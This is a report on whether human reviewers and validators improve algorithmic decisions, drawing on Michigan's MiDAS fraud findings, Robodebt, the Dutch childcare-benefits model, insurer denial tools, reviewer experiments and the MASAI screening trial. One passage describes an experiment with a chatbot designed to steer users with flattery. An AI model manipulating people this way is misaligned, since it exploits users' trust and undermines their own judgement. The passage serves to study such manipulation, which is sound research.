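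Reviewers may also have aims that differ from the model's target. The child-protection score in Grimon and Mills's trial predicted entry into foster care, but the teams had to decide whether an investigation would help. A family with a high score may gain little from another visit if its circumstances haven't changed since the last one. Deciding not to investigate that family counts as an override, but it can be right even if the prediction is accurate. Judging the teams only by how well they predicted foster care would overlook some of their good decisions.

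This explanation is weaker in the mid-Atlantic city, because the law told judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Judges might still have cared more about violence than about missed court dates, but 91% of them did worse than the algorithm when Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. The judges also weren't clearly giving up accuracy for racial fairness. About a third of them produced smaller racial disparities than the algorithm, and the more accurate judges tended to be fairer.

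## Public investigations of decisions that people were supposed to review

Some staff in the field studies made better decisions than an algorithm would have made alone, and others made worse ones. Governments often require human review without checking whether their reviewers improve decisions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings that call for people to oversee algorithms in public agencies. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

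Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people from an algorithm's errors. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve every output. Staff with real discretion often use it badly. He cites American judges who overrode recommendations to release defendants and so detained more people, and London police who thought a face-recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they actually were. None of the documents defines "meaningful". Several call for giving reviewers explanations of the output, but in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong outputs more.

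Green's second claim is that requiring human review itself does harm, because it makes a faulty tool look safe and shifts blame for its errors to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man based on a face-recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigative work. Green also criticises a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consult a risk score when sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. He argues that the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, the judge's discretion hasn't resolved the court's concern about relying on it.

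Green proposes that an agency first justify the tool in writing, rather than simply remove the reviewers. The report would need evidence that the tool suits the decision, that it is accurate and that people can oversee it. The evidence on oversight would come from experiments, first with lay volunteers and then with the staff who would use the tool. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council has used a similar procedure to decide on surveillance technology since 2018.

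### How far the argument holds

Newer field evidence weakens Green's first claim. The Colorado child-protection teams that saw a risk score, and the Dane County judge, seem to have decided better than the algorithms alone would have. Green himself mentions Allegheny County's call workers as an exception. The results for the mid-Atlantic bail judges support his claim, since most of them did worse than the algorithm. Together, these studies justify saying that an agency can't assume its reviewers help, but not that people are unable to do the job.

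The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out that a person in the process may serve purposes other than correcting errors, such as giving reasons or treating the applicant with respect. A reviewer who catches few errors might still serve those purposes. Green agrees that some decisions need human judgement for ethical reasons, but he objects to policies that promise protection from errors and don't provide it.

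The harder disagreement is about what to do while the evidence is missing. For most decisions, Green would leave people to decide alone until research shows that an algorithm helps them. This is cautious only if unaided staff do reasonably well, and the Colorado teams did better with a score than without one. His experiments would also be too easy to pass if they contained more errors than reviewers see at work. Even so, a test of this kind would probably have stopped the system Michigan introduced in 2013.

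### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013 to detect benefit fraud. According to FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016), a state report described the system as designed to work without human intervention. The agency also laid off hundreds of employees who had investigated fraud, as Undark reports in *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*.

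The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan gave the fullest public description of the process in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* (2020), a ruling on whether five claimants could sue the system's contractors. When an employer's wage records didn't match a person's claim, the software sent the claimant a questionnaire, which she had 10 days to answer online or 14 days to answer on paper. If she didn't answer, the software recorded that she had intentionally misled the agency. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same result, even if she stated elsewhere on the form that she hadn't meant to give false information. The program had no way to assess intent, which fraud requires.

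The penalty was up to four times the overpayment. The agency demanded that one claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. She had missed a questionnaire on the agency's website and admitted deleting its emails because she was no longer claiming benefits. If claimants did not appeal within 30 days, the agency could take their tax refunds and then part of their wages.

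Another rule created false discrepancies. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but entitlement to benefits depended on each week's earnings. A consulting firm, CSG, advised the agency to spread a person's earnings evenly across the quarter when neither the person nor the employer gave usable details. Suppose a woman earns $1,300 a week for four weeks, loses her job, and truthfully reports no earnings for the other nine weeks of the quarter. Her employer reports $5,200. Spreading that over 13 weeks gives $400 a week, so she appears to have hidden $400 in each of the nine weeks when she claimed benefits.

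### What the investigators changed

The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later reviewed the old ones. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results for 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. The software had decided 40,195 of these on its own, and reviewers reversed 85% of them. The software had started the other 22,589 cases and referred them to an investigator, and reviewers reversed 44% of those.

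Several other published percentages each measure something different. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the best known, an error rate of 93%. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the counts behind that rate, which cover only the first batch of cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives an interim figure for cases with staff involvement. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) cites a state audit for a figure based on appeals.

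| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 93% | Fraud findings reversed in the first review (20,965 of 22,427) |
| 85% | All unappealed automatic findings reversed by the end of the review |
| 47.5% | Findings with some staff involvement reversed by May 2017 (6,872 of 14,454) |
| 44% | All unappealed findings with an investigator reversed by the end of the review |
| 92% | Appeals in which the fraud finding was not affirmed |
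| 41% | Appealed agency decisions of every kind that judges reversed or modified in the year to September 2016 |

A reversal meant the accusation of fraud was wrong. According to the Talent Investment Agency, in most of these cases the person had still received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended to cheat. The reversals are also an imperfect measure of whether fraud occurred, because they depend on the judgement of a state agency that was by then under pressure from courts and politicians.

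The investigators' review may not fully explain why their error rate was about half that of the other cases. If the cases they received had been like the others, with 85 wrong accusations in every 100, they would have had to clear 73 of the 85 innocent people and none of the 15 guilty ones to bring the share of wrong findings down to 44%. That is a catch rate of 86% and a false override rate of zero, far better than most reviewers managed in the experiments and field studies.

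The court's account makes such a performance unlikely. When staff decided a case, they used the same decision rules as the software, and they still treated an unanswered questionnaire as fraud. The agency may have referred cases with better evidence to its investigators, so fewer of those accusations would have been wrong from the start. Nobody assigned cases at random, and the published results leave out the accusations that investigators dropped, so the investigators' contribution can't be separated from the choice of cases.

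"Staff involvement" could also mean that an employee did very little. An employee opened the cases against another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, but the records mark the decisions as "batch", the label for an automatic step. The steps followed each other within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. A witness for the agency nevertheless said that an examiner had made the findings.

### Who could have stopped it

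MiDAS applied rules rather than a statistical model, and the judge called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The software mostly did what the agency had asked for. The fault lay in the rules, which treated silence as proof of intent and allowed quarterly wages to be spread over weeks. In the interim count, 72% of the reversals with staff involvement concerned averaged quarterly wages. An investigator who applied these rules correctly would confirm a false accusation. Poor data may have added to the errors. Government Technology reports that the software reviewed claims as old as 2007, and that CSG had warned of extra problems with records converted from the old system.

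CSG had recommended that the software only propose decisions and that an examiner review each one. Under its design, an examiner would have needed a manager's approval to reject a proposal, which would have made it easier to agree than to disagree. CSG also advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to accuse claimants of fraud, though that reluctance may have been one of Michigan's better safeguards.

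Warnings about the system came from the agency's own staff. In a later opinion in the same case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan quotes Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, as saying that he recommended against the decision rules for fraud but his advice "went unheeded". The court could not determine which director he had told. Sharon Moffet-Massey, the agency's director at the time, said she turned off the automatic findings because staff had told her the system was finding fraud too often. In September 2015 the federal Department of Labor told her that an automated system may not decide that someone committed fraud. She replied that the regulations contained no such limit. These accounts come from sworn statements that no trial has tested. The events they describe resemble the failures in financial firms, where employees also recognised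 a fault before anyone with authority repaired it.

### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's welfare agency made a similar error with averaged income. From 2016 it ran, on a large scale, the debt-recovery scheme that became known as Robodebt. The software compared the annual income people had declared for tax with the income they had reported to the agency every two weeks. If a person did not explain a difference, the agency could spread her annual income evenly over the year and demand repayment of any benefits above what she would have received on that average income. A student who worked full-time over the summer and claimed benefits during term could therefore be told to repay money even though she had reported her income correctly.

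Under the earlier procedure, staff investigated discrepancies themselves and could ask the employer for pay records before claiming a debt. The new scheme left that work to the recipient, who might have to find payslips from several years earlier. This saved the agency most of the labour, but it also removed the step at which somebody would have noticed that the apparent debt came from the averaging.

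The income-averaging rule was unlawful because entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, which an annual average does not show. Lawyers in the responsible department had said in late 2014 that the plan did not appear to fit the legislation. The arithmetic was correct, and no predictive model was involved. More human review would have helped only if reviewers had collected the actual fortnightly figures, because staff who averaged the income by hand would have produced the same unlawful debts.

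Appeals did identify the problem. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, decided that averaging could not by itself prove a debt. The government did not stop the scheme or challenge his decision in a higher court, where a ruling would have bound the agency. The tribunal did not publish such decisions, so most other recipients could not learn of his. The government conceded the point only in November 2019, in a Federal Court case. A royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, concluded in July 2023 that Robodebt had been neither fair nor legal.

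### The Dutch childcare-benefits model

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a statistical model to score applications for childcare benefits by their risk of being incorrect, and an official then examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. One of the inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials received no information about why the model had given an application a high score.

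An official in this position can check an application for mistakes, but not whether the reason for selecting it was sound. She may assume the model detected a problem and keep looking until she finds an irregularity. Allegheny's call workers could at least compare the score with the caller's account.

Officials could have checked every selected file perfectly and still missed the discrimination. Suppose 5% of both Dutch and non-Dutch applicants make a mistake, and the tax authority checks 2% of Dutch applicants and 10% of non-Dutch applicants. Every mistake the officials find is real, but a non-Dutch family that has made one is five times as likely to face a demand for repayment as a Dutch family that has. The pattern appears only when someone compares how often each group is selected, which is a task for validators. The Dutch data-protection authority investigated and ruled in July 2020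 that the tax authority's use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory.

Much of the harm came from a harsh rule that let the tax authority reclaim a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, if parents had made a small mistake, such as failing to pay part of their own share of the costs. Many of these families came under suspicion by routes other than the model, so the harm of the wider scandal, over which the Dutch government resigned in January 2021, is not a measure of the model's errors.

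Appeals worked worse in the Netherlands than in Australia. For years the highest Dutch administrative court accepted the tax authority's all-or-nothing reading of the law, and it changed its position only in October 2019. Until then, appeals couldn't expose the bad rule because the judges applied it too, and a family's failed appeal looked like evidence that the tax authority had been right.

### American health insurers

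Health insurers in the United States say that their own doctors or staff make coverage decisions, so the dispute is about what these reviewers do. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used software to reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A doctor cannot open a patient's file in that time, so the doctors can only have been confirming what the software proposed. Cigna disputed the report, saying that the software compares routine tests with the diagnoses they are approved for and speeds up payment, and that nobody goes without care because the review takes place after treatment.

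UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth developed nH Predict, a tool that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. In a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, families of patients with Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of the federal insurance programme for older people, allege that the company used the tool to refuse care in breach of their insurance agreements, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026). Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports an allegation that the tool overrode physicians' decisions.

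Optum, UnitedHealth's health-services business, denies this. A spokesperson told Becker's that the tool only helps inform families and care providers about what support a patient may need (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). Optum says coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan, and that the lawsuit has no merit.

The two sides therefore describe different failures. If nH Predict's estimates are wrong and staff have to follow them, both the model and the review have failed. If staff decide independently and still refuse too much care, the problem is in the criteria or how staff apply them, and a better model would not help. Internal records could settle which account is right by showing how often employees departed from the tool's estimate and what happened when they did.

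The plaintiffs are still seeking such records and preparing their case. In February 2025 the court let part of the lawsuit go ahead, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge fully or partly granted the plaintiffs' document requests in six of seven categories. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) then reset the deadlines for evidence and for deciding whether the case can proceed on behalf of all affected patients. In August the two sides were arguing about whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence against claims that members had paid too much for their insurance, according to the *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). None of these rulings decides whether the tool caused wrongful refusals.

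### Why successful appeals don't give the error rate

In their original complaint, the families put nH Predict's error rate at 90%, because patients who appealed had won about that often. They also said that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, 100,000 refusals would lead to about 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The appeals don't show how many of the other 99,800 refusals were wrong.

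Figures for the whole Medicare Advantage programme are less extreme, but they also don't show whether the refusals that nobody appealed were correct. The research organisation KFF found that in 2023 patients and doctors appealed about 12% of refused requests for advance approval, and insurers fully or partly reversed about 82% of the refusals that were appealed. The share of all refusals that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from about 10%, if every unappealed refusal was correct, to about 98%, if none was. These figures cover all refusals, whether or not an algorithm was involved.

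People who appeal are not a random sample. A patient with a strong case and a helpful doctor is more likely to appeal than one who suspects the insurer is right, so the reversal rate among appeals is too high to represent the decisions that nobody appealed. But some people with strong cases never appeal because they are too ill or did not see the notice. An appeal can also succeed on new evidence, so a reversal doesn't always mean that the first decision was careless. Michigan's Talent Investment Agency noted that hearings often bring out facts it had not received before.

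Michigan is unusual because the state reviewed the cases that nobody had appealed. Open Minds reported that appeals had affirmed only 8% of fraud findings, and treated this as an error rate of 92%. The state's review reversed about 70% of the unappealed findings, including those made with and without an investigator. The 92% figure was therefore too high, though the system was still wrong far more often than right. The comparison is approximate, because the appeals in the audit may come from a different period and some may have ended without a ruling on fraud.

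Appeals also resolved only 4,955 of Michigan's fraud cases from the period, about 7% of the total. The federal court found that many people learned of the accusation only after the deadline had passed. The agency sent two different notices with the same title and form number. Neither explained why the agency thought the person had acted intentionally, and the agency did not mention that people could appeal late for good cause.

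People who appealed could wait a long time. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Grant Bauserman objected promptly to a December 2014 accusation and a bill for $19,910. The hearing office sent his case back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015. The agency declared its findings void that September, almost ten months after making them, and returned his money. By then it had already stopped issuing automatic findings for everyone.

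Lawyers had noticed the surge of successful appeals earlier, and the surge was probably the most useful information that the appeals produced. A sudden rise in reversals for the same reason suggests a fault in the rule or the software, though it doesn't show how many people the fault affects. The agency was best placed to see the pattern, but its procedures treated each appeal as a separate dispute.

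Compensation took much longer than correction. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants could seek damages for the violation of their constitutional rights. In the federal case, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (Sutton, 2023), an appeals court ruled for two of the agency's supervisors, finding that the four remaining claimants had not shown a breach of clearly established law. The state's Court of Claims gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024 (Michigan Department of Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). Bridge Michigan reports that more than 3,000 people will share it after nearly nine years of litigation.

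A small random check could have revealed the fault in weeks, without waiting for anyone to appeal. In November 2013 the agency could have picked 100 of its first automatic fraud findings at random and telephoned the people concerned. If 85 of the findings had turned out to be wrong, the agency could have been 95% confident that the true error rate was between about 77% and 91%.

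## Which designs of validation and review work better

A random check could have shown Michigan's agency that most of its fraud findings were wrong, but not which kind of review would have prevented the errors. To learn that, researchers have to change one part of a check and measure the effect on decisions. They have often done this for human review, mostly in short experiments but once in a trial with more than 100,000 women. The evidence on validation is less direct and comes mainly from inspections, retests and investigations of failures.

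### Deciding before seeing the advice

A reviewer who sees the model's answer first may only look for reasons to agree with it. "Cognitive forcing" means designing the process to interrupt this habit, for example by asking reviewers for their own answer before showing them the model's. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

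*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing designs with 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. In the ordinary version, people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. One forcing version made them answer first, another made them ask for the suggestion, and the third made them wait for it.

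| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the catch rate, but people with no AI still did much better on the same meals. Total accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that forcing also led people to reject more of the correct suggestions. Rough calculations from the rounded averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time in the ordinary version and 67% with forcing. If the AI had been wrong on only 5% of meals, total accuracy would have been about 69% in the ordinary version and 65% with forcing. A forcing design that hardly changes total accuracy when a quarter of the advice is wrong could therefore make decisions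 worse with a more accurate model.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that recording a judgement first works better than waiting. Forcing may also help some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy thinking hard gave a fully correct answer, including the best replacement, 2% of the time without forcing and 11% with it. For everyone else, the rise from 3% to 6% was not statistically significant.

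Later evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a preregistered experiment with 150 people, used a chatbot designed to steer participants with techniques such as flattery while they planned a trip and a work presentation. Without protection, participants followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations. A warning at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%, but a warning that also required a written reply had no detectable benefit. Each version had only 30 participants, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit. Resisting a chatbot's manipulation is also a different task from correcting a model's unintended errors. However, *AI Watchdog* cites an earlier experiment in which forcing also failed to protect people from a biased AI.

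Changing the order in which people read a file may not be enough either. *Bias is persistent*, a preregistered experiment on criminal risk assessment without AI, tested the advice to read the most relevant information first. The advice did not protect people's judgements from irrelevant details about the case.

### Explanations that people can check

An explanation helps a reviewer catch an error only if it contains evidence of the error. In the meal experiment, the AI's mistakes came from failing to recognise an ingredient in the photograph. Its explanations covered the carbohydrates and flavour of possible replacements, so they could be accurate and still support the wrong choice.

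*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* used tasks in which an explanation is easier to check. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations, which leave some of the thinking to the reader, made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions, but full explanations worked better. A full explanation of a path may help because people can add up the distances themselves.

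Breaking a decision into parts could also improve human review. A court may issue a default judgment against a defendant who never responds, but someone must first check that the claim meets a list of legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI tool that assessed each requirement separately. The tool was more accurate than unaided people on every requirement. People who used it did at least as well as the tool alone on most of them, and they caught most of its mistakes. They sometimes followed wrong recommendations, but the gains from following correct ones were larger. The study compared people with and without the tool, so it does not show how much of the benefit came from dividing up the decision.

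*From Text to Trust* (2025) tested software that chose which of a language model's analyses to show with each recommendation. Participants predicted people's incomes and whether defendants would reoffend. Those who saw the selected analyses almost always had the lowest rates of both following wrong advice and rejecting correct advice, so the analyses seem to have done more than make people suspicious.

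*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations about fairness made decisions fairer in a parole experiment. Fairer decisions are not necessarily more accurate, so this does not establish that reviewers caught more wrong predictions.

### Training, feedback and time

Telling reviewers that a model makes mistakes takes almost no effort. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) tested such warnings in experiments where participants classified tissue samples with help from a biased AI. The warnings reduced how much participants adopted the AI's bias. The samples, the diseases and the AI were all fictitious, so participants could not rely on medical knowledge. Doctors might respond differently, and the effect of a warning may fade if they see it every day.

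Feedback on results could help reviewers learn where a model fails, but they may struggle to use it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) found that physicians had difficulty learning from evidence that contradicted an AI's suggestions. The physicians saw the AI's classifications and what happened to patients who did or did not receive a treatment. They were not told whether anyone had validated the system, and may have assumed that someone had. Telling reviewers which kinds of case the model gets wrong may therefore be more useful than giving them a list of outcomes, though the experiment did not test that approach.

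Watching reviewers can change their behaviour without making them more accurate. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers followed AI recommendations less often when an evaluator from human resources could see how much they relied on them. The difference was equivalent to rejecting 14% of the recommendations they would otherwise have accepted. A bank that praises loan officers for acting independently of the scorecard may get more overrides of correct scores.

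Evidence on workload is weaker. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* reports widespread concern that clinicians will rely too heavily on AI under time pressure, but this concern does not establish that they do. The waiting design in the meal experiment gave people more time to think, and it worked about as well as the other forcing designs. To measure the effect of workload directly, a bank could randomly assign some officers 60 files a day and others 120, with the same planted errors in both sets.

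### The MASAI trial

Mammography screening provides the best evidence on how to divide reviewers' time. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each scan. A meta-analysis suggests that the second reading finds about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, but it doubles the number of readings, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether a model could be used to select the scans that need a second reading.

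In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe a trial in which a computer randomly assigned each scan to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of scans at each level. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those scored 10.

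The radiologists could see the score. They first read the images without the software's marks and then, if the score was 8 or more, looked again with suspicious areas marked. For the riskiest 1% of scans, they had instructions to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They could refer difficult cases to a meeting of two radiologists.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the screening results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. The table's counts of false alarms and interval cancers are calculated from the published figures.

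| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among recalls | 772 | 765 |
| Scan readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 per 1,000 (about 82) | 1.76 per 1,000 (about 93) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

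AI-supported reading detected 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The trial mainly aimed to check that interval cancers did not rise by more than 20%. Their rate was 12% lower in the AI group, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This narrowly rules out a rise of more than 20% but does not establish a reduction. Gommers acknowledges in Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that the trial was not large enough to show one.

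The AI group had 76 more detected cancers but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance may explain part of this gap, and some of the additional cancers might otherwise have stayed hidden until the next screening or never caused harm. Of the 76, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue.

The rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% needs the same caution, because most of it could have occurred without preventing any interval cancers. Sensitivity here is the number of detected cancers divided by the total of detected and interval cancers. If the AI group had detected 338 cancers but still had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 78.4%. Earlier detection may still help patients, and the AI group had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) or of more aggressive types (43 against 59). But the trial was not designed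 to measure deaths.

MASAI also changed several things at once. Routing must account for most of the fall in readings, but the additional detections could have come from the marks, the visible scores or the instruction to recall the riskiest 1%. Radiologists at one hospital unit read all the scans, using one make of scanner and one AI system. Fifteen of the 16 radiologists had more than two years' experience in breast imaging, and only those 15 could read scans alone. A clinic with less experienced staff could get worse results from the same routing rule.

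### Why routing can save work

In earlier tests on past scans, the same software gave its highest score to 87% to 90% of the cancers that screening had detected. If 10,000 scans include 50 such cancers, about 44 would be among the 1,000 scans with the highest scores. A second reader who looks only at those 1,000 would see a cancer in about one of every 23 scans, compared with one in 1,500 among the other 9,000. Since people miss fewer targets when targets are more common, sending her only the high-scoring scans may also make her more accurate.

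But the software gave its highest score to only 45% of the interval cancers in those tests. Human readers had missed these cancers or they could not yet be seen, so the score is a weaker guide to the cases where a second reader might help most.

As a safeguard, MASAI had a radiologist read every scan, and the model decided only how closely each one was checked. In AJMC, Gommers stresses that AI-supported screening still requires at least one human reader. The example bank lacked this safeguard because it reviewed only close calls. Even when a person reads every case, a low score can make the reader less careful. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists in the German screening programme spent less time on scans that the AI had labelled normal. This saves time but makes a missed cancer more likely when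 the label is wrong.

Other designs give the AI a different role. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* calculated the effect of replacing one of two readers with AI. Ordinary readings would fall by 46.4%, but disagreements needing another opinion would rise by 60.3%. Because the calculation counts each of these opinions as five ordinary readings, total reading time would fall by only 32.1%. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* simulated two designs on 306,839 past cases and found savings of about 40% with almost no change in detection. Such calculations reuse decisions that people made without AI, so they miss any change in behaviour once readers can see its output.

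A third design keeps the AI's result from the radiologists until they have read the scans. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which scans with high AI scores went to a group discussion even if both radiologists had cleared them. This saves no reading time, but it keeps the human and machine judgements separate, because the radiologists cannot defer to a result they have not seen. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* advises against averaging the results of such trials with MASAI's, because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

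Sending uncertain cases to people also helps only if people can do better on them than the model. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gave people 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. The AI had answered 76 of them wrong, so its confidence was a useful signal of likely errors. But showing people the AI's two most likely answers did not meaningfully improve results on those 76. People seemed to over-rely on the AI less when they answered smaller parts of each question without seeing its answers.

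### Routing in public services

A confidence score can also be an unstable basis for choosing which answers a person reviews. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, used the language model GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, and compared eight reasonable set-ups that varied in their instructions, examples and output format. Their accuracy against human coding was similar, at 68.2% to 70.3%. But a rule that sent every answer with a confidence score below 0.99 to a person would have selected 0.9% of the answers under one set-up and 41.0% under another.

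For 1,200 questions, that is the difference between 11 reviews and 492. The score was not a calibrated probability that the answer was correct, and in some set-ups the software could take it from text the model wrote before its final answer. An agency that changed the model's instructions could therefore end up sending almost no answers to reviewers without noticing that its routing rule had stopped working.

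An agency could instead send a question to a person whenever the eight set-ups disagree. Yorke found that on 191 questions, all eight gave the same answer and it differed from the human coding. The main set-up got about 364 questions wrong in total, so this rule would have sent at most 48% of its errors to a reviewer.

No reviewers took part in the study, so it shows which answers reviewers would have received but not what they would have done with them. The human coders may also have made mistakes, and some questions could reasonably belong to more than one topic. These labeling problems could affect the estimate of missed errors but not the finding that routing can vary this much.

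### Seeded tests

Airports have run seeded tests, with deliberately planted errors, for decades. Software called threat image projection adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. The software notifies the screener that it was a test if she reports the item, or that she missed something if she clears the bag. She gets practice on objects she may never see in a real bag, and her employer gets a record of how often she misses them.

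A screener who learns to recognise the stored images will score better without getting better at finding new threats. The software also tests only one part of airport security. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover investigators had taken mock explosives or banned weapons through American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. This result shows why an organisation should also test the whole process, though it does not give a catch rate for X-ray screening because the tests covered searches of passengers as well as bags.

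At the example bank, a loan officer reviews 120 files a day. If 1% contain planted errors, she sees about six a week and needs around 17 weeks to see 100. If she catches 60 of them, the 95% confidence interval for her catch rate runs from about 50% to 70%. Ten officers together would see 100 in less than two weeks, enough to estimate the team's overall catch rate with the same precision. The bank also needs files in which it knows the model is right, to measure how often officers wrongly override it.

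Errors planted to test a checker must resemble the errors the model itself makes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes dividing the checker's miss rate on the model's own errors by its miss rate on planted ones. If reviewers miss 45% of the model's own errors and 30% of planted errors, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio above 1 means that the test overstates how well the checker catches the model's errors. The bank would have to investigate a random sample of reviewed files thoroughly to find the model's errors that reviewers missed.

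Seeded tests are better established as a way to measure how many errors reviewers miss than as a way to reduce that number. They might keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare, but seeding 1% of cases is probably not enough. Cancer was present in about 1% of cases for the radiologists who missed 30% of the cancers inserted into their normal work. A higher rate would take up more of reviewers' time and make the test less like their ordinary work.

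### Does validation need a separate department?

American and European bank supervisors differ on how to organise validation. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, SR 26-2, quality depends on how rigorous and effective the review is "rather than on organizational structure". The ECB wants banks to strengthen their independent validation functions so that models are continually challenged and repairs are followed up.

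The Federal Reserve still expects reviewers to be independent enough to stay objective, and it warns about conflicting incentives between developers and validators. The dispute is only over whether a bank can achieve that independence without a separate function, for example by having one team's developers review another team's model.

The main argument for a separate validation function is that it protects validators from people who want a model approved. Separation is also easy to inspect, because a supervisor can see who decides a validator's pay but may not be able to judge how thoroughly the validator checked the model. The argument against relying on separation is that separate functions also fail, as JPMorgan's did with its trading model.

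*Builder, Defender, Breaker* offers a way to test independence by looking at errors. Let *b* be the chance that developers make an error in some part of a model, and *t* the chance that validators miss an error there. Averaged over all parts, the share that contain an undetected error is

average of *b* × average of *t* + covariance of *b* and *t*

The covariance is positive if validators tend to miss errors in the same parts of a model where developers make them. Suppose half of a model's parts are hard. Developers make errors in 20% of the hard parts and 4% of the easy ones, while validators miss 60% of errors in hard parts and 20% in easy ones. These rates average 12% and 40% across all parts, so if they were unrelated, 4.8% of parts would contain an undetected error. The actual share is 6.4%, because both groups do worse on the hard parts. Moving the validators to another department would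 not change this if they had the same training and used the same methods.

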